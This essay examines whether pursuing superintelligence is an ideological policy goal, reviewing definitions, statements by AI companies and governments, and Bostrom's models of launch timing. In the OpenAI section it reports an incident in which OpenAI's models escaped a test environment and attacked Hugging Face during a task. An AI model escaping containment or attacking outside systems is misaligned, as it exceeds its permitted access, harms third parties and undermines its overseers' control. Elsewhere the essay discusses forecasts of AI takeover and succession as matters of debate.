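# Superintelligence as a policy goal: the charge that it is an ideology, and the replies

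## What superintelligence means and what it is to make it a goal

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive fields. For decades, mostly mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed the idea. By 2026, several large AI companies had said they were trying to build it, and the United States government had begun to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. Critics hold that the pursuit has become an ideology, and that it steers money, research and regulation towards a goal nobody has justified. Defenders reply that work people want for ordinary reasons is likely to produce superintelligence, so governments have to plan for it whether or not anyone makes it a goal.

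The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly over what "superintelligence" means, but more over what it means to call something a goal.

### The word

The modern idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes at length. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its makers could. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make,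 provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that some later quotations drop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its current sense. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted wisdom and social ability among those fields as well as creativity in science. Newspapers now tend to use the version from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Rafizadeh quotes in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine well ahead of ordinary people in every field, but behind the leading specialist in each, might meet the 2014 definition, read loosely, but would fail the 1998 one,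 which compares it with the best humans. That stricter comparison is the one at issue when companies and governments talk of superintelligence as something new in the world.

Bostrom's 1998 paper defines superintelligence almost entirely by performance, leaving open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a conversation in real time. Without that exclusion, superintelligence would have existed for centuries. The definition specifies how capable the system is but not what it is for, so someone who announces the goal of building one has yet to state its purpose.

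Breadth separates superintelligence from AI that is superhuman in one field. In a lecture critical of Bostrom's book, Wilks (2019) explained that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, grades a machine's performance within a single domain on a scale that runs from subhuman through par-human and strongly superhuman to optimal. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in all cognitive domains. The "optimal" grade is needed for domains such as noughts and crosses, where no machine can beat a competent person. A laboratory that sets out to build the best possible predictor of protein structures is therefore not aiming at superintelligence, even though its system would be superhuman in that field.

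Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to distinguish from superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches humans across most cognitive or economically valuable work, though people dispute the definition. Hanna and Bender (2025), two critics of the industry, point out in *The Myth of AGI* that OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made the test $100 billion in profit. On paper, superintelligence differs from AGI in how far it exceeds human ability. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested that a superintelligence would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He also described an intermediate stage, in which AI is more intelligent than any human but by a smaller margin.

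In practice, the line between human-level AI and superintelligence is blurry. According to the notes of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, human skills are diverse and machines are already far ahead in some of them, so a machine at least as good as a person at every skill would be much better at many. It might look "very super-human" when it first counted as human-level. This is one reason an argument about AGI often applies to superintelligence too, though not always, since a system can replace most office workers without outthinking the best physicists.

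Some writers doubt that the word refers to anything. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that the term risks treating distinct capacities as a single property that engineers can simply increase. Chalmers admitted that his own argument assumes intelligence can be measured and compared across different systems, and that someone might reject this assumption.

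The objection is more serious for some uses of the word than for others. A field-by-field definition needs no single scale, because one can compare the machine with the best people in mathematics, medicine and negotiation separately, and ask whether it is far ahead in each. The comparison with the mouse and talk of a system "a thousand times smarter" do need a single scale. The objection is most serious for a policy goal, since somebody has to be able to tell whether the goal has been met. Donovan (2025), a long-time supporter of fusion energy, makes this point in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* He writes that fusion researchers know what they are aiming at, while it is not clear how anyone would measure success with superintelligence.

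### Predicting, preparing, aiming, valuing

A policy goal is an outcome that an organisation or government commits itself to bring about, and that it uses to allocate resources and judge success. Believing that an outcome will happen, or preparing for it, is different from making it a goal. For example, a government can expect its population to age and prepare for that without trying to make it happen.

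Suppose a national statistics office uses counts of births, deaths and migrants to predict that a third of the country will be over 65 by 2060. The finance ministry prepares by raising the pension age and paying for more geriatric nurses. Another ministry may respond to the forecast by trying to slow the change with child benefits. None of these people has to want an older population.

A government that aimed at an older population would set a target, say a median age of fifty, put money behind it, and count a year in which the median fell as a failure. Governments do not do this. They aim at longer and healthier lives, and foresee an older population as a side effect. A government that valued an older population for its own sake would be stranger still. It would think a higher median age good even if nobody lived longer or better because of it. Philosophers say that a thing valued in this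 way has final value, or is an end in itself, while a thing valued for what it brings about has instrumental value.

People can hold these attitudes in almost any combination. They pursue goals they do not expect to reach and prepare for floods they think unlikely. A person can even value something for its own sake and never pursue it, because it is out of reach or would require giving up too much.

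Each attitude toward superintelligence has, or nearly has, its own public record. Prediction came first. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. Nothing in the passage suggests that Turing was recommending this. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". That is also a prediction, while his call for "sensible" regulation is a proposal for preparing. The quotation does not state an aim, though a listener may well infer one because Amodei's company builds frontier models.

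A forecast can also lead people to oppose what it describes. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and in the same post urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded to the warning by calling for a ban. Like Wang, she takes the forecast seriously, and she wants the law to prevent it from coming true.

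Statements of superintelligence as an aim are also easy to find, and they usually include a forecast. At the White House in January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the chairman of SoftBank, said that AGI was coming very soon but was "not the goal", and that artificial superintelligence would come after it and solve problems people never expected to solve. Hanna and Bender put this remark, which combines a prediction, an aim and a justification, at the head of their essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in a *Wall Street Journal* article that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". Gazetteer SF's *Asshole shrugged* criticizes the article. Zuckerberg's wording presents a decision as a forecast, because readers who accept that superintelligence will exist are no longer considering whether Meta should build it. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move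 to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* finds the same shift in the new American terminology, from whether to build superintelligence to how to win the race for it.

The last attitude, valuing superintelligence for its own sake, is much harder to document. Good wanted the ultraintelligent machine built early because, as he wrote in his opening line, "the survival of man" depends on it. Son offered solutions to problems as his reason. In his article, Zuckerberg names invention as the technology's "primary purpose". These reasons are all instrumental. They may be insincere, or they may no longer guide anyone's decisions, but a critic who thinks so has to show it.

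### The critique as an argument

Set out in steps, the case against superintelligence as a policy goal runs as follows.

1. Powerful actors aim at superintelligence.
2. They treat it as an end in itself.
3. The belief that supports the aim is ideological.
4. The aim distorts research, funding and regulation.
5. So these actors should drop the aim or restate it.

Hanna and Bender assert something close to the first four steps, though mostly about AGI. They say that executives and investors describe AGI "as if it were an inevitable and ultimate goal for technology development", that some of its definitions suit the adherents of "fringe ideologies", and that its vagueness helps rich men escape accountability while they collect private and public money. Donovan's argument is relevant to the fourth step. He says that hype draws resources away from hard engineering problems and from specialised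 tools that already work, and he rejects the idea that society can neglect climate change now because a superintelligence will fix it later. ITWeb's article is relevant to the third and fourth steps, as it claims that once AI looks unstoppable, questions about evidence, cost and accountability sound like resistance to progress.

The steps include different kinds of claim. Step 1 is factual, and budgets, hiring and internal measures of success are better evidence about it than speeches. Step 2 is also factual, but it concerns what people value. A rough test is whether an actor would still want superintelligence if some duller technology delivered the same cures and the same growth. If not, the actor values it as a means.

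Step 3 combines factual and evaluative claims, and much depends on what "ideological" means. If it only means that the believers share a worldview, the step is true of nearly every political programme and supports no further conclusion. The critics need a stronger sense, in which an ideology is a widely held set of beliefs that misrepresents social reality and thereby helps to sustain some group's power. Whether the beliefs mislead, and whether they sustain anyone's power by doing so, are factual questions. The claim that this power is objectionable is evaluative, and critics seldom state it separately.

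The factual part of step 4 is that the aim changes where money, talent and legislative time go. "Distorts" adds the judgement that the change is for the worse. Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits of an intelligence explosion, and the end of the human race among its dangers. Someone impressed by those benefits could accept every fact about diverted funding and still think the diversion was sensible.

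Step 5 is evaluative, and it does not follow from the other four without the further premise that the aim does more harm than good, or at least more harm than some available substitute. It also combines two recommendations that need different support. If nobody can tell what would count as success, that is a reason to restate the goal, but restating it would not help if success would be a disaster.

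Steps 2 and 3 also matter less to the conclusion than their prominence in the debate suggests. A company that wants superintelligence only to cure cancer can still deprive other cancer research of money, while a company that loves the idea for its own sake but spends little on it and lobbies nobody does no harm. A critic who can establish step 4 has most of what the conclusion needs, even without the charge of ideology.

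### The reply as an argument

Defenders reply that superintelligence is a foreseeable result of work that people want for other reasons.

1. People want better medicines, software and research tools, and they will go on paying for the AI that supplies them.
2. This work will probably lead to superintelligence, whether or not anyone aims at it.
3. Public bodies ought to plan for developments that are likely and would have very large effects.
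4. Planning for a development does not require wanting it.
5. So public bodies ought to plan for superintelligence, whether or not anyone should aspire to it.

The first two premises are factual, the third is evaluative, and the fourth is a conceptual point, which the pension ministry example already illustrates. Almost all of the dispute is about the second premise.

Chalmers gave a careful version of that premise. He argued that there will be AI of at least human level, then AI that exceeds any human, and then superintelligence. He qualified every step with "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. This makes the conclusion much weaker than "inevitable", since people could decide against superintelligence and the argument would still be sound.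 He also allowed centuries for all this to happen. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but would have been surprised to see it within three decades, and he noted that Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

Other writers reject the forecast more directly. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the story that AI will pass human intelligence and take over. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, and they favor policies that build resilience and reduce uncertainty. On the other side, Rafizadeh cites OpenAI's report that thousands of coordinated AI agents had produced a formal proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. If the proof holds up, it is strong evidence of AI's ability in mathematics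 but weaker evidence of its ability across virtually all cognitive fields, although Good's mechanism requires only skill at designing better machines.

The reply can hold even for readers with considerable doubt on this point. Chalmers thought that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion was reason enough to consider what forms it might take, and governments plan for pandemics on the same principle. A reader who puts the probability at five per cent can still accept the conclusion, though not much spending based on it.

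The words "whether or not anyone aims at it" are more open to challenge, because superintelligence differs from an ageing population in this respect. The people who will be seventy in 2060 are already alive, but superintelligence will exist only if engineers build it, and some of those engineers have jobs because their employers want it built. The forecast therefore depends partly on people aiming at superintelligence.

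The reply's conclusion is also compatible with the critique's, since a government can plan for superintelligence while declining to seek it and telling companies to stop seeking it. The reply works only where critics have mistaken a forecast for an aim. A company or government that has funded and set targets for building superintelligence can't use it as a defence, and would have to argue that the aim is good.

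## Who has adopted superintelligence as a goal

Many quotations support the critique's first premise, that powerful actors aim at superintelligence. It is harder to show that this aim governs what they do, and that they mean superintelligence rather than something smaller with the same name. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, interviewed three critics of AGI as a research goal. One of them, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, described an "illusion of consensus", in which people talk about the goal as if everyone knew what it meant and agreed that it was good. The companies' statements about superintelligence have the same problem, because the companies use the word for several different projects.

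### OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its stated goal several times. Its 2018 Charter gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome. If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Under this wording, building AGI is a means to benefiting humanity. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) instead presented developing AGI as the company's new mission and serving humanity as its original goal. The Charter does not mention superintelligence.

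Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named superintelligence as an aim of the company in January 2025. He wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". His reason was that superintelligent tools could speed up science and innovation far beyond what people can manage alone, and so increase prosperity.

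Five months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. He suggested first solving alignment, which he described as getting AI systems to learn and act on what people collectively want over the long term. The next step would be to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any person, company or country. Even this most explicit statement of OpenAI's aim included conditions on how people would control and share the technology.

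The word "superintelligence" is nearly absent from OpenAI's main statements of purpose in 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the goal was to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He mentioned superintelligence once, as something that a few companies might control. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change in its headline as "Less AGI, more power question". In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed three current goals in *Built for broad benefit*: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. They did not use the word "superintelligence". They also called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

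This does not show that OpenAI has given up the aim. An automated AI researcher is close to the machine in Good's argument, which designs its own successors. Altman had described the use of AI tools in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman and Pachocki, however, said they wanted the automated researcher because people will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. Someone could want it for that reason and foresee superintelligence as a result without aiming at it. But that reading fits OpenAI less well, because Altman had named superintelligence as the company's aim the year before.

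Altman's later remarks also suggest that he is still interested. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported a podcast interview from that July in which Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and added that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "the next thing". He seems to think a long-held goal is nearly complete, though an interview is weaker evidence of company policy than a published plan.

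The same interview shows how hard it is to tell whether the goal has been met. Altman expects a gradual transformation during which daily life still seems normal, and Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that each new capability could then count as another sign that it has arrived. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed that the singularity was here. Discussing an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, he said the models had been trying to complete a task that people had set and that OpenAI was still able to shut them down.

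### Safe Superintelligence, SoftBank, Meta and Microsoft

Safe Superintelligence Inc. is the clearest example of superintelligence as a goal. The company, which its investor Sequoia Capital lists as founded in 2024, has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In its founding statement, it calls this its mission, its name and its entire product roadmap. It has chosen its team, investors and business model to suit, and says the arrangement protects the work from short-term commercial pressure. It therefore cannot easily claim that superintelligence is a side effect of selling something else. The statement opens with a forecast that superintelligence is "within reach", and the rest is about building it. The company gives very little reason for wanting one. It calls building a safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of the time, but mentions no disease it would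 cure and no other use.

Masayoshi Son of SoftBank told the company's 2025 shareholder meeting that he wanted SoftBank to be the biggest platform provider for what he calls artificial superintelligence (ASI) within ten years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025). In a message to investors the same day, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, he wrote that among the company's goals "none shines brighter than the realization of ASI". He expected a few leading ASI companies to generate value equal to at least 5 per cent of world output within a decade, perhaps with profit margins approaching 50 per cent. He also said the purpose of the whole effort was happiness for everyone.

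A year later, Son (2026) restated the aim in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, describing "bringing ASI to life" as the challenge for his seventies. SoftBank is mainly an investor, so it contributes by owning or backing companies in the four areas he considers essential: AI models, chips, data centres with their power supply, and robots. At least on paper, its investments follow the stated aim, since SoftBank Group describes its Vision Funds as central to becoming the leading ASI platform provider.

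These statements contain two goals: that ASI should exist, and that SoftBank should be its leading supplier. SoftBank would achieve only the first if a competitor ran the main ASI platform. The second is easier to check, and Son has also set a target for SoftBank's growth. He wants its net assets to rise from ¥74 trillion in June 2026 to ¥1 quadrillion in 2042. The first has become harder to check. In 2025 he described ASI as exceeding human capabilities by a factor of 10,000, which assumes a single scale of ability that nobody has. In 2026 he wrote that ASI must be defined "in a fuller sense, guided by wisdom", which is attractive but even harder to measure.

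Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter for Meta, *Personal Superintelligence*, also opens with a forecast, that developing superintelligence is "now in sight". Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's vision is to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone". His main reason was personal empowerment, by which people would use the technology to pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. Meta's actions fit the announcement. According to Mint, Zuckerberg renamed the company's AI work "superintelligence labs", used nine-figure salaries to poach researchers and began building a data centre the size of Manhattan.

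The product Zuckerberg describes in his letter might not be a superintelligence. It knows its user well, sees what they see through a pair of glasses, and helps them create things and be better friends. An assistant could do this without being better than the best physicists or negotiators. Zuckerberg set no threshold of ability, so Meta could declare success with a system well short of the standard definition. But he also wrote that AI would allow discoveries people cannot imagine today, and Meta's spending suggests something more ambitious than a good assistant. The most reasonable reading is that Meta is aiming for superintelligence but has not decided how capable the system must be.

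Microsoft uses the word more narrowly still. When Mustafa Suleyman joined the company in 2024, its agreement with OpenAI limited what he could do, according to Goldman and Kahn in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). In November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman defines superintelligence in roughly the usual way but says that Microsoft is building "humanist superintelligence", which would tend to be specific to one domain and have limits on its autonomy. He denied that it was "a mountain for its own sake", and his reasons for building it included better medicine and cheap clean energy. He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported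 that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

Suleyman's main example is a system for diagnosing patients. He reported that it solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's difficult case challenges, while human doctors reached about 20 per cent at most. That would make it superhuman in one narrow field. A collection of such systems would amount to superintelligence only if together they covered nearly all fields. Suleyman wrote that no one he had met could give a reassuring answer to how people would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. He then asked whether people should pursue superintelligence, avoid it, or develop some alternative form. If his essay is an accurate guide, Microsoft uses the name "superintelligence" but has so far adopted a different goal. A critic might reasonably worry that a "superintelligence team" with a large computing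 budget could easily drift towards the general kind, although that is not Microsoft's stated aim.

### Alibaba, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Accounts of Alibaba's position differ. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech in Hangzhou in September 2025 called "The Path Toward ASI". Gao and Li, in *Alibaba eyes artificial superintelligence as ultimate goal, says CEO*, described ASI as the company's true destination. In the English transcript published in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, however, Wu mostly makes predictions. He says AGI "now appears inevitable" and will be followed by ASI. He describes three stages on the path to ASI: AI learns from people, then assists them by acting in the world with tools, and finally surpasses them by improving itself. He places the present in the second stage and expects ASI to help with medicine, new materials, clean energy and interstellar travel.

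Wu said Alibaba would be a "full-stack AI service provider", selling everything from chips and cloud computing to models, and the company's own account of the conference quoted him in similar terms (Alibaba, 2025). He said its investment would help the industry develop and "welcome the era of ASI". This is close to preparing for superintelligence, although Alibaba also trains some of the models that would bring it about. The speech was still unusual, because heads of large Chinese technology companies prefer to talk about "inclusive AI" and rarely discuss surpassing humans, according to *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025).

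Leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also made forecasts, though often about AGI rather than superintelligence. Mint quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as seeing "many trend lines up to 2027", and reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI to match human capabilities within a decade. Both companies tend to emphasise safety when describing their own work. Anthropic says it puts "safety at the frontier", and Google DeepMind's researchers published a paper in April 2025 on safeguards against disasters from AGI. These forecasts and statements don't commit either company to superintelligence as a goal.

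It also does not rule out that the two companies are aiming at superintelligence. Both build frontier models, and Mint describes the leading firms as accelerating their pursuit of AGI because each is convinced that the others would continue anyway. Hendrix says that many AI researchers recognise AGI as an explicit or implicit goal, even where people at companies such as Anthropic dislike the term. So it is fair to say that the two companies have forecast very capable AI and are working on it. To claim that they aim at superintelligence, a critic would need evidence from their plans or budgets that they would count anything less as a failure.

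### Governments

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closer than any other official American body to recommending superintelligence as a policy goal. It recommended a publicly funded "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. Its definition of AGI included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is nearer to superintelligence than to AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it. But the Commission can only advise Congress, which had created no such programme a year later.

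In November 2025, the US government created the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI in scientific research. President Trump's executive order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform, which will train scientific models and run robotic laboratories. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the priorities include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The administration argued that scientific progress had stalled despite rising research budgets, and it wanted to greatly increase the productivity of federal research within a decade. It described AI as "a scientific tool" and mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. The mission could fully succeed with systems that outperform humans only at specific scientific tasks, such as designing materials.

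The fact sheet's second goal, to "win and stay ahead in the AI race", appears throughout American policy. Mint reports that Trump vowed the country would "do whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI. In the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president referred to "global AI dominance" and made it national policy to promote AI innovation and security. The order directs officials to set a threshold of cyber capability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government early access to such models. The threshold determines which models officials examine, and the policy can succeed even if no developer reaches it.

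A country can lead the world in AI at any level of capability, including today's, as long as its rivals are behind. If every country stopped short of superintelligence, the United States could still be dominant. In practice, a government that wants to stay ahead may feel that it has to pursue whatever its rivals pursue, so wanting to lead and wanting superintelligence can result in similar decisions. But if countries could agree on a limit and check that everyone kept to it, a government that wanted only to lead could accept the agreement without giving up its goal, unlike one that wanted superintelligence. The executive branch's new name for AI obscures the difference between these goals, since an official promise to lead the world in "Super Intelligence" does not commit the government to building anything smarter than people.

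The first premise is therefore true of some companies but, on this evidence, not of the American government. Safe Superintelligence and SoftBank hold superintelligence as a goal, and so does Meta, though it defines the term loosely. OpenAI held it openly in 2025 and probably still does. Microsoft has announced a narrower project, while the public statements from Alibaba, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are mostly forecasts. Critics of these companies can often quote the aim directly, but critics of American policy must also argue that a government trying to lead in AI will end up behaving like one trying to build superintelligence.

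## Wanting superintelligence for its own sake or for what it brings

Some critics say that companies pursue superintelligence as an end in itself. This is a claim about motives, and public statements can't settle it because almost every statement mentions some benefit. Philosophers and sociologists have drawn distinctions that make the claim easier to test.

### Ends, means and how a means becomes an end

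Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that philosophers often confuse the question of whether people value a thing as an end or as a means with the question of whether its value comes from the thing itself or from another source. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, illustrates the difference with a miser, who values money for its own sake although money is only good for what it buys. She also notes that something can be useful when nobody values it, as penicillin was before its discovery. A critic who shows that a company treats superintelligence as an end has therefore shown what the company values, but not that superintelligence would be worthless.

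In Korsgaard's best-known example, which Tucker quotes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, people who want mink coats would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas were warmer, so warmth can't be all they want. The same reasoning suggests that an actor treats superintelligence as an end if it would keep pursuing it after accepting that another route serves all its stated purposes better. The actor has to accept this because a company that carries on out of doubt about the alternative is behaving sensibly. The alternative has to serve all the purposes because a new cancer drug, for example, is no substitute for someone who also wants cheap energy.

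Tucker doubts that the coat has final value, because any explanation of why it matters leads back to the value of something else. His objection points to a weakness in the test. Buyers may refuse the coat because they want status, and a company may refuse a better route to cures because it wants profit, fame or power over its rivals. Failing the test shows that an actor's stated purposes are not the ones guiding it, but a critic needs more evidence to show that it has no hidden purpose. Still, a government that funds the company for the sake of the cures has reason to complain whether or not the company has a hidden purpose.

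An organisation can also fail the test without anyone in it valuing superintelligence for its own sake. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* described how this can happen in bureaucracies, through what he called the displacement of goals. Officials first follow rules to serve the public, but their careers depend on following the rules, so in time they treat compliance as the point of the job.

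In a hypothetical laboratory, the founders want to speed up drug discovery and decide that general AI is the best way to do it. They hire people who are good at general AI, pay bonuses for benchmark scores and raise money by promising the next model. Ten years later, a rival's specialised system is finding drugs faster. If the laboratory switched, most of its staff would lose their standing and its investors would lose the plan they had backed, so it carries on with general AI even though nobody there ever decided that general AI was good in itself.

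It is hard to say whether this has happened at any real company, because outsiders rarely see one face a clear choice between superintelligence and a better route to the same benefits. For Safe Superintelligence, outsiders have no stated purpose to use in the test, because the company's founding statement names no use for its product.

### Welcoming a successor

A few writers openly value superior minds for their own sake. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected the machines to surpass their makers and thought people could accept this the way ageing parents accept that their children will outlive them.

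Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a method by which AI systems learn from trial and error, expressed a similar view in the last part of his 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument is mostly a forecast. He argues that no single body decides for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will eventually gain resources and power. He concludes that AI, or people augmented by it, will succeed humanity as it is now. He then suggests that people could regard these successors as their offspring and be proud of them. This evaluation doesn't follow from the forecast, since someone could accept all of the forecast and be horrified by it.

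Daniel Faggella, who hosts another podcast, is more direct about the aim. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode with Sutton as guest, he says the programme is about "what's after man" and how people should "define and create a worthy successor". He wants people to bring about a successor, but only a worthy one. A superintelligence could be brilliant at everything and still not deserve to inherit the world, so his view does not support building just any superintelligence as soon as possible.

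Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, is harder to classify. Its founders wrote that they had no special loyalty to biological life. They wanted civilisation to become more intelligent and use more energy, which they described as following a tendency in physics. For them, greater intelligence is part of the goal itself. Many who have since adopted the label seem to want cheaper energy, faster growth and less regulation, and would presumably be satisfied if something other than superintelligence delivered these.

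Moravec, Sutton and Faggella would be right to refuse the duller technology if they welcome the existence of a greater mind, because no vaccine can replace that. Calling this irrational would be unfair, since most people think some minds matter for their own sake, and it is not obvious that only human minds can. A successionist can add that humanity will change beyond recognition over a million years anyway, so people are choosing between kinds of descendants.

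A superintelligence need not be conscious. It could far exceed the best scientists and negotiators while nothing mattered to it, and it is hard to see why such a machine would be valuable in itself. Even if it were conscious, people could value new minds without giving them everything, just as parents can be glad to have children without wanting the children to replace them before they have finished with their own lives. A government would also have trouble justifying the pursuit of superintelligence for its own sake, because it answers to living citizens, few of whom have asked for machines to succeed them.

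These views show that some people want superintelligence, or something like it, for its own sake. Sutton also works at Keen Technologies, which is trying to build AGI. But a researcher's philosophy is weak evidence of an employer's goal, and the leaders of the largest companies give other reasons for wanting superintelligence.

### Bostrom on delay and risk

Bostrom has made two very different instrumental arguments. In one, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he reasoned that if humanity could one day settle other galaxies, every year of delay would prevent an enormous number of worthwhile lives. He nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than one per cent of the available time, while extinction would waste all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage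 point would therefore be worth such a delay. In this argument, he counts future people who may never exist and values technology only for the lives it makes possible.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves those future people out and asks what would be best for people who are alive now. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

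(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

A second model allows waiting. People die at an annual rate m₀ of 1/40 before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe begins at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is

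t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay under the formula is a little over nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year's research would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but the deaths of people during that year would cancel the gain. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is just under four years. If it removes only one per cent a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too slowly to make up for the deaths.

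Bostrom then finds that discounting later years of life at 3 per cent a year usually lengthens the delay, and so does aversion to risk. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it, though only up to a point. He expects safety research to go fastest when developers have a working system but have not yet released it, because researchers can study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

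Bostrom's argument passes the substitution test. In his models, superintelligence is valuable for what it does for people's lives, so it becomes less urgent if something else can do the same. He says that the best launch date could be considerably later if an effective anti-ageing therapy arrived without AGI. For example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time.

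The argument is weaker as a guide to action because it assumes that a launch which does not kill everyone will deliver the medicine. If a safe superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of producing rejuvenation, and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40 years, average life expectancy after a safe launch is 176 years, and the acceptable risk falls from 97 to 77 per cent. If the chance is one in a hundred, the acceptable risk falls to 25 per cent. That is still very high, but the 97 per cent figure depends heavily on an assumption about medicine that nobody can check.

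The simple model also counts only average years of life. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that killed 97 people in every 100 and gave the other three 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, because the average would be 42 years. Few people would accept that bargain on behalf of their neighbours. Bostrom's later models add aversion to risk and extra weight for the worst off, which answers part of this objection, but they do not address whether anyone may impose the risk on people who refuse it.

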